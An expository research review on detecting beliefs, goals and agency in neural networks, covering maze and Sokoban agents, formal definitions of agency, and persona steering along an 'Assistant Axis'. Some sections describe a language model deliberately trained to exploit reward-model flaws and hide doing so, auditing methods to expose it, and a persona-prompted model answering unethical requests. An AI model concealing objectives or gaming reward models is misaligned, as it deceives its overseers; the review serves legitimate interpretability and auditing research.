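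The extraction method is the same for every agent and contains no information about the environment, so the probabilities must come from the agent. This answers the worry that an alignment map could do the computing itself. But the theorem concerns only the agent's behavior and doesn't determine how the agent encodes what it knows. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without a separate state for any probability. Even where theory determines which information a network must keep, the encoding may vary. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process that has 36 belief states, even though those states are not linearly decodable.

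The assumption that an agent succeeds at every goal is also demanding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open network from OpenAI, on navigating mazes that it could observe in full. The share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and had more walls. Non-linear probes recovered a coarse map from the network's activations, with the approximate positions of the agent and its destination, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. After the network had reasoned in writing, the map became less distinct and information about the next move became more prominent. The agreement between the map and the moves is only a correlation. An activation edit like those used on Othello-GPT could move the destination on the decoded map without changing the maze, which would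 show whether the agent uses the map to choose its moves.

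## Identifying goals

To predict where an agent will go in a maze, we need to know its goals as well as its map of the maze. Two agents could share every belief about the walls and the cheese but move differently because one seeks the cheese and the other avoids it.

### What a goal has to do

A goal combines with beliefs to select the means to an outcome, so an agent that finds one route blocked should look for another. To count as a goal, an internal state has to specify an outcome, such as being where the cheese is, rather than a movement, such as turning left. Changing that state should also redirect the agent in many situations, including ones the experimenter didn't use to identify it.

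An experimenter can easily mistake a belief for a goal. Suppose an agent seeks cheese, and the experimenter alters its record of where the cheese is. The agent will go to the new place in any maze and around any obstacle. Its goal is still cheese, but it is wrong about where the cheese is. Changing the goal would make it head for something else, such as the exit, while its record of the cheese's location stayed correct. These changes are hard to tell apart in a simple agent that uses the cheese's location only to walk there.

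### Stored and tacit goals

Some goals are stored in one place, like the destination in a navigation app, where changing one entry changes the whole route, but other goals have no such entry. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's play, but no line of its code contained anything like that instruction. The tendency came from many rules working together, much as a chess player's habits lead them to move knights correctly.

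Two robots might both deliver parcels to room 12. One stores "room 12" and plans a route from a map. The other has a rule for every junction, with alternatives in case a door is closed. Both reach room 12 even when someone blocks the usual corridor. Changing the stored entry to "room 15" redirects the first robot, but redirecting the second requires rewriting its rules junction by junction. The second robot's goal is tacit, meaning that it exists only in the overall pattern of what the robot does.

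A neural network may also encode a goal in its weights without representing it in any activation. If a network always pursues the same outcome, its activations don't need to represent which outcome that is. A probe can't learn to detect something that is the same in every example, and an interchange intervention needs a second input on which the variable has a different value. Both methods therefore work best on agents that switch between goals.

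### Cheese in a maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They called this *goal misgeneralization* because the network could still navigate well but pursued the wrong outcome.

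*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in the 25 squares nearest the corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach it. The network seemed to have two goals and to pursue one or the other depending on the circumstances.

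The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

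Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the mouse head for the matching place and ignore the real cheese. This worked well near the usual route to the corner and poorly elsewhere. Mini and colleagues measured the effect as the mouse's per-step probability of staying on the direct path to a chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

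These edits show that the channels influence where the mouse goes, but they probably changed a belief instead of a goal, since the mouse went where the network registered cheese. In another experiment that supports this reading, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect, although strengthening a desire for cheese should have made the mouse seek cheese more often. The tendency to approach cheese may therefore be in the later weights, which turn the cheese's position into moves.

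### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that plays Sokoban well plans its moves in advance.

The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. The researchers trained probes on these activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths became more accurate when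 the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving. In some levels, the network first planned a short route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one, as an agent with a goal should.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They used the probes' directions to alter the activations, marking the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions.

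| What the edit redirects | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets. Some disturbances may drive the player off the short route, which leaves only the long one. The clearest result is for boxes at layer 3, where random directions almost never worked.

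Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a network of the same design stores its plan in individual channels, which can be read without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which a box will move right. They identified 59 such path channels among the network's 96. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, and erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. When they edited the box and player channels to cause a different move, the network made that move 88.1% of the time.

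They also worked out how the plan grows. Some weights start short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets. Others extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a piece runs into an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another route can grow. Using this account, they multiplied the extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

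Both studies are strong evidence of plans, which are means to a goal rather than goals themselves. In Sokoban, the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets is the same in every level, so it doesn't have to be recorded in the network's activations. The nearest thing to a stored goal is the set of weights that starts paths at the targets. Activating a target channel on an empty square would only make the network misrepresent where a target is. Changing the goal would require altering the weights so that paths started at another kind of square.

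### A search that found no stored goal

Bush also looked for goals in Craftax, a simplified relative of Minecraft that gives an agent many different things to do, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. *Searching for Goals* describes this search, which used a transformer with about 5 million weights.

Linear probes accurately predicted which of several possible goals the agent was pursuing, but so did probes given only the game's own description of the scene. The player's surroundings and possessions usually make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent its goals explicitly.

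The probes' equal performance is weak evidence for this conclusion, because both kinds of probe will do well if the scene makes the goal obvious, whether or not the network represents the goal. The failed edits are stronger evidence, although they tested only the directions that these probes had found.

Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent further on a single reward, such as one for killing cows, and transferred only the most-changed weights to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. Bush suspected that the transferred weights strengthened reflexes, such as approaching a nearby cow, and was unsure whether they evaluate actions by how well those actions serve a goal.

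If this is right, the agent resembles the chess program: we can predict much of what it does by saying that it wants coal, but it has no entry for "coal" that a planner uses. The transferred weights also came from new training, so their success doesn't show that the original agent had a goal in the same place.

### A useless key

Goals should be easier to find in language networks, because the prompt sets the goal and researchers can change it from one run to the next. Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode a rough map of a maze from GPT-OSS-20B, then used the map to interpret the network's mistakes. On average, 82.5% of its moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. Many of the mistakes may therefore have come from false beliefs about the maze rather than the lack of a goal.

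A small transformer trained on the network's activations also decoded rough plans. It predicted the network's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the network had reasoned in writing, and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the network always fetched the key first. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The network still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the destination and one passed over a key, the network collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

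This attraction to keys is probably too weak to call a goal, since the network reached its destination in 98.9% of the runs without a door. A harder test would put the useless key behind a wall. An agent that merely steps towards nearby keys would get stuck at the wall, but one with the goal of getting the key would go around it.

Arghal and colleagues intervened on the activations in a small experiment. They paired mazes that differed only in where the agent or the destination was, and copied activations from the network's run on one maze into its run on the other. In 456 attempts, copying them at any one of three layers never changed the chosen move. Copying them at every layer at once did change the move, but this does not locate a goal, because replacing all the activations for the text of the maze amounts to giving the network the other maze, and replacing all those just before the answer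 amounts to copying the other answer.

Moving the destination also changes a belief, since the agent's task is still to reach the destination. To test for a goal, an experimenter could keep the maze the same and record the activations when the prompt tells the agent to fetch the key. If swapping part of those activations into other runs sent the agent to the key, in new mazes as well, that part would be a good candidate for the goal.

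### Networks with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language network a hidden objective and challenged auditors to discover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are automatic graders that score a network's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The network first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these and to conceal that it was doing so.

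*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that automated auditors did so in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program pooled the findings of many auditors. The automated auditors' most useful tools were interpretability methods and a search of the training data. But a sparse autoencoder helped them only if it had also been trained on the invented documents, so they may have been using it as an indirect way to search those documents.

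Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a method that avoids this problem. One copy of the network turns an activation vector into a written description, and another turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards both copies when the new vector is close to the original. This training didn't use the invented documents, but both copies had already learned from them because they started from the audited network.

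With this tool, automated auditors could discover the objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders still did not help. In a typical success, an auditor got the network to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of its activations that mentioned known biases of reward models. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Those from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

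An auditor succeeded by showing that the network knew of its biases as a documented flaw of reward models. This knowledge is a belief, which becomes part of a goal only if it combines with something like a desire for high scores. The network could instead have learned 47 separate habits while knowing about the study. The five biases left out of the further training can help distinguish these explanations, because the 47 habits would give the network no reason to act on the other five.

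An even better test would be to give the network new information. If a document reported that reward models give higher scores to answers that mention rivers, a network with the general goal should start mentioning rivers. Researchers could also look for a single activation pattern whose removal stops all the biased behaviour, including behaviour they had not used to find the pattern.

Other audits have recovered hidden information from activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained networks to answer questions about another network's activations. They tested this on networks whose objective was to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the text given to the networks, but the method identified it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

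*AuditBench* covers more behaviours, with 56 networks that each have one of 14 hidden tendencies. An automated auditor identified the tendency in 35.5% of runs through conversation alone, and in 58.0% with a tool that gave the network many varied passages to continue. That tool does not need access to activations. Tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of networks, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on networks trained more strongly against confessing.

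One network, for example, was biased against laws regulating AI. The auditor found this bias in one of 16 runs by conversation, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but two tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15. Many of the tendencies in *AuditBench*, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, are also closer to habits than goals, so detecting them doesn't require finding a goal.

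### Goals that agree in training

If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, the same moves reach both the cheese and the corner, so the reward is the same whichever goal the network pursues. A single internal pattern might therefore play the role of both goals, and then there would be no fact about which one the network is pursuing.

The same problem occurs outside mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

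The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied seems to have separate patterns for the cheese and the top-right corner. They computed a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which the open path reached higher up. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made it less likely to go to the cheese, and doing both at once produced both effects. This would be hard to explain if one pattern served both goals. However, subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, so the vector may carry information about the layout of the maze.

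This network was also a fairly easy case. During training, the cheese could be in any of 25 squares, so it was useful for the network to track the cheese separately from the corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with the cheese confined to regions ranging from one square to 225. The network trained with the cheese always in the same square would be a better test of whether two goals can share one pattern.

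Two kinds of swap could distinguish the possibilities. In each, the experimenter copies the candidate pattern from a run on a second maze into a run on the first. For one swap, the second maze has the cheese in a different place but the same open corner, and for the other, it has the cheese in the same place but a different open corner.

| What the pattern stands for | Swap from a maze with different cheese | Swap from a maze with a different corner |
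|---|---|---|
| The cheese | Mouse changes course | No change |
| The corner | No change | Mouse changes course |
| Both together | Mouse changes course | Mouse changes course |

Mini and colleagues' figures of 40% and 11% come close to this comparison, though their second mazes differed in other ways too. The Sokoban results show that the experiment should also include random edits of the same size.

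Separating two objects doesn't always show which one an agent is pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze in which the cheese sits on a dish during training. Moving the cheese away from the dish doesn't reveal the mouse's goal if the mouse can't reach the cheese, because it then loses no reward by going to the dish.

An agent's actual goal may also be one that nobody has proposed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment by training more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes. On a screen, yellow consists of red and green light, and the network receives the two as separate grids of numbers. Most agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, as if their goal were based on colour. But when the line was green, many agents chose it over the gem, while others,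 trained identically except for the random seed, chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that each agent had learned to find the object mainly through either its red or its green colour values, and that chance determined which. An agent that relied on green would seem to prefer shape in one test and colour in another. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. Probes for "yellow" and "line" could both have succeeded in the training mazes, but both labels would have been misleading.

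Such tests put the network in situations that never arose in training, but its trained weights already determine what it will do in them. The tests therefore don't create a distinction that was absent from the network. Predicting behavior in new situations is also a main reason for wanting to know a network's goal. Because networks trained from different seeds differ, a goal found in one may be absent from another with the same design and training data.

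Researchers can test methods for finding goals by changing how agents are trained. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. Researchers could compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that runs to the end, using the original levels, where both behave alike. A method that identifies goals from activations should distinguish the two agents.

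Two goals can also lead to the same behavior because one is a means to the other. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could not use every key. To find out whether the agent treats keys as a means or as a goal in themselves, an experimenter could open every chest and check whether the activation pattern for keys still directs the agent's moves.

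Different parts of one network may learn different goals. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have one part that chooses moves and another that estimates future reward. In the coin game, the first part learned to go right, while the second learned to associate reward with a particular location. The two parts agree in ordinary levels, but a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its reward estimates could predict the wrong moves wherever the two differ.

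## Identifying agents

When parts of one network learn different goals, it is unclear whether each part is an agent or only the network as a whole. There may be no fact to discover, because being an agent may depend on the describer as well as the system. On Dennett's account, an agent is anything whose behavior people can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Researchers have turned this idea into formal definitions, which can produce conflicting results even in simple cases, such as a mouse looking for cheese.

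### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A *device* hypothesis lists how the system responds to each input. An *agent* hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

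M_agent is the probability of the observed path averaged over the agent hypotheses, weighted by how plausible each seemed beforehand. M_device is the same average over the device hypotheses.

Suppose a mouse reaches some cheese by taking the correct turn at each of ten forks. There are 1,024 possible lists of left and right turns, so if all are equally plausible, M_device is 1/1,024. If the only agent hypotheses are that the mouse seeks cheese and that it avoids cheese, M_agent is 1/2, and the probability that the mouse is an agent is 99.8%. With a single fork, both averages are 1/2 and the probability is 50%. The probability also falls to about 50% with ten forks if the observer adds the device hypothesis "turn towards the smell of cheese" and gives it half the total weight of the device hypotheses.

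Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a small maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a number lower by 1 means odds about 2.7 times higher.

| Path through the maze | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
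| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypotheses scored 64.5 and agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1, so the system looked like a device. But agents that could occasionally change their goal scored 30.3, and with them included the system looked like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on which hypotheses are considered, and describe it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

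### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes accidents such as a stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the stone would not change if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. Because of some ice, it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right therefore leads to the cheese with probability

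pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

If more ice lowers p to 0.25, the same choice succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. The procedure for finding out whether it is an agent is roughly as follows:

1. Change one feature of the world, such as the ice or the cheese's usual place, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. Record whether its choices change.
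2. Make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a means.
3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If it also stops responding to the cheese's usual place, its earlier responses depended on what its choice could achieve. The choice then counts as an agent's decision and the cheese as its goal.

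Oddly, this definition counts the process that trains a maze-solving network as an agent, but not the trained network. The network will generally keep making the same moves if someone reverses its controls after training, whereas training with reversed controls would have produced a different network. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have changed the design.

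The procedure's results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. In a network like those that played the coin game, the procedure finds two agents if the causal model separates the part that chooses moves from the part that estimates reward, and one agent if the model combines them.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a further problem with Kenton and colleagues' procedure. It requires someone to label some variables as events, such as the mouse's position, and others as the rules that govern them, such as the slipperiness of the ice. In the mouse example, the procedure finds an agent only with these labels, although the causal structure is the same either way.

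Their own proposal measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. For a maze, it amounts to

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)) ]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, s is what the system observes, a is the action it takes and n is the number of possible actions. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. π_β is the behaviour of an imaginary system that pursues the goal with skill β and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the imaginary system takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so it acts at random if β is 0 and almost always takes the best action if β is large.

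Suppose cheese is worth 1 to a mouse and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse heads for visible cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction comes from β = log 2, and the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 + log 2 = 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the scores, because a smaller β compensates.

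An outcome can also score high because it is a means to a goal rather than the goal itself. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A mouse that runs to the cheese to eat it therefore scores at least as high for reaching the cheese as for eating it.

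### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. They describe a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from looking for cheese. They then replace the mouse with a stone, which can't do better than stay where it is. In a third case, there is a black hole instead of cheese, and it swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so every choice is again optimal. If acting optimally were enough for having a goal, even a stone would have one, and so would almost anything else.

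MacDermott and colleagues' score is sensible in all three cases. If every way of behaving has the same expected utility, the most random way to achieve it is to act completely at random. Predictions based on the goal are then no better than chance, so the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the result for the black hole depends on how one formalises the mouse's choices, but equal utility gives a score of 0 under any formalisation.

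They also object that the highest possible score in a maze without cheese is 0, so all behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues intend the score to measure evidence for a goal, and a lack of evidence doesn't show that the goal is absent. The mouse may still want cheese, which an experimenter can test by putting some in the maze.

Deciding how finely to specify a goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or later, for its own sake or to stave off hunger. The problem arose in one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, where an agent on a small grid earned a reward for reaching any of four squares. Its best strategy was to head for the nearest ones. The agent scored 18.9 when measured against the actual reward but 35.4 against a goal found by a search, because its behaviour fitted the narrower goal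 of reaching only those nearer squares.

Removing the nearer squares would show whether the agent would head for the others. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions can be tested in a similar way, such as whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. Distinctions that would make no difference in any situation can safely be left open. But nobody can test every situation, so a claim about what the mouse wants is always relative to the alternatives that someone has tried.

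Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. However, this experiment tested whether different networks store a task in the same way, and researchers didn't need that to be true to find and edit plans in Sokoban-playing networks.

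Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Arghal and colleagues decoded rough maps and plans from a language model navigating mazes. They also rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the destination. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This is evidence that the model wasn't just following a habit, such as drifting towards one corner, which could be mistaken for a goal in a single set of mazes.

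### Whether a frame makes agency arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together form a *reference frame*:

- **Boundary:** what belongs to the system. The boundary of a learning system could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Source of action:** which causal variables decide whether the system produces its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't.
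- **Goal:** what counts as meaningfully pursuing one. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could count as having the goal of 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation:** which changes count. A fixed table of responses adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but the table itself never changes.

These choices need not be arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call them that. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and it is not considered arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform. Both statements are true, a simple rule converts one into the other, and observers using either frame agree on whether the train will hit the buffers.

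Agency is similar in some ways. Once the variables and the goal are fixed, the mouse's score is a fact about the mouse. Observers with different frames must also agree on what the mouse will do if the cheese moves. But no general rule converts a judgment about agency in one frame into a judgment in another. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to later work.

Agency is also less arbitrary than the comparison with motion suggests. The train and the platform are equally good frames for describing steady motion, but some frames for agency lead to worse predictions than others. We can predict more by treating a thermostat and its heater as one system that keeps a room warm than by treating half the thermostat as an agent. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible standard for choosing a frame. The choice would then depend on what people want to predict.

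Definitions based on internal states also need a frame. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) examines whether a machine's states can consistently be interpreted as beliefs about surroundings it can't fully observe. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences its surroundings, so having one doesn't show that the machine does anything.

### Weights, runs and characters

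At least three things could count as the agent in a language model. One is the weights, which are the same in every conversation. Another is a single run, in which the model processes and continues one text. The third is the character the model is writing as, such as a helpful assistant or a villain in a story.

The weights do nothing until someone runs them, but a run can adapt even while the weights stay fixed. If an assistant reads partway through a task that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may choose a different command. Kenton and colleagues require this kind of response of an agent.

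One run of a network may contain several sets of goals. If a network writes a negotiation between a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one, attributing either goal to the whole run would predict the other character's lines badly. A useful measurement of goals also needs outcomes beyond the text, such as whether files are deleted. Text alone is not enough because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that output.

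Chen and others (2025) found directions in a network's activations for traits such as flattery, and used them to detect changes in the network's character after further training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in three open networks (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) for a direction that tracks the assistant character itself.

Lu and colleagues had each of three networks answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged its activations for each role. The roles varied mainly along one direction, which was similar in all three networks. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were at one end, close to the networks' ordinary assistant character, and roles such as bard and ghost were often at the other. Lu and colleagues then computed the *Assistant Axis* by subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant.

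Moving the activations along this axis changed who seemed to be speaking. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and described itself as a language model. When its activations were pushed away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than a decade of experience in software. Pushing activations towards the assistant made the networks less likely to comply when a prompt cast them as a character willing to do harm.

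A gentler intervention changes the activations only when their component along the axis falls below a minimum τ:

h_new = h − min(φ·h − τ, 0) φ

For example, if φ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), τ is 3 and h is (2, 1, 0), the component is 2, and the formula raises it to 3 by changing h to (2.6, 1.8, 0). Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to such prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results on these tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

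The axis doesn't specify the new character's goals. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but a network playing a demon gave more harmful answers. The assistant also seems to draw on characters that existed in the network before it was trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed versions of Gemma and Llama without that training towards the assistant along the axis, the models produced more text in the voices of therapists and consultants.

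The character can also change during a conversation. In conversations with simulated users, the networks stayed close to the assistant character when discussing code, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or asked about the network's own awareness. The user's latest message predicted a reply's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted little of the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). So the position seems to depend more on that message than on a lasting state of the character.

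In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitated insider trading, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations gradually returned to the assistant's usual range. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. The weights had not changed and the instruction to play the broker was still in the text, so an observer could have predicted the refusals only by noticing that the assistant was returning.
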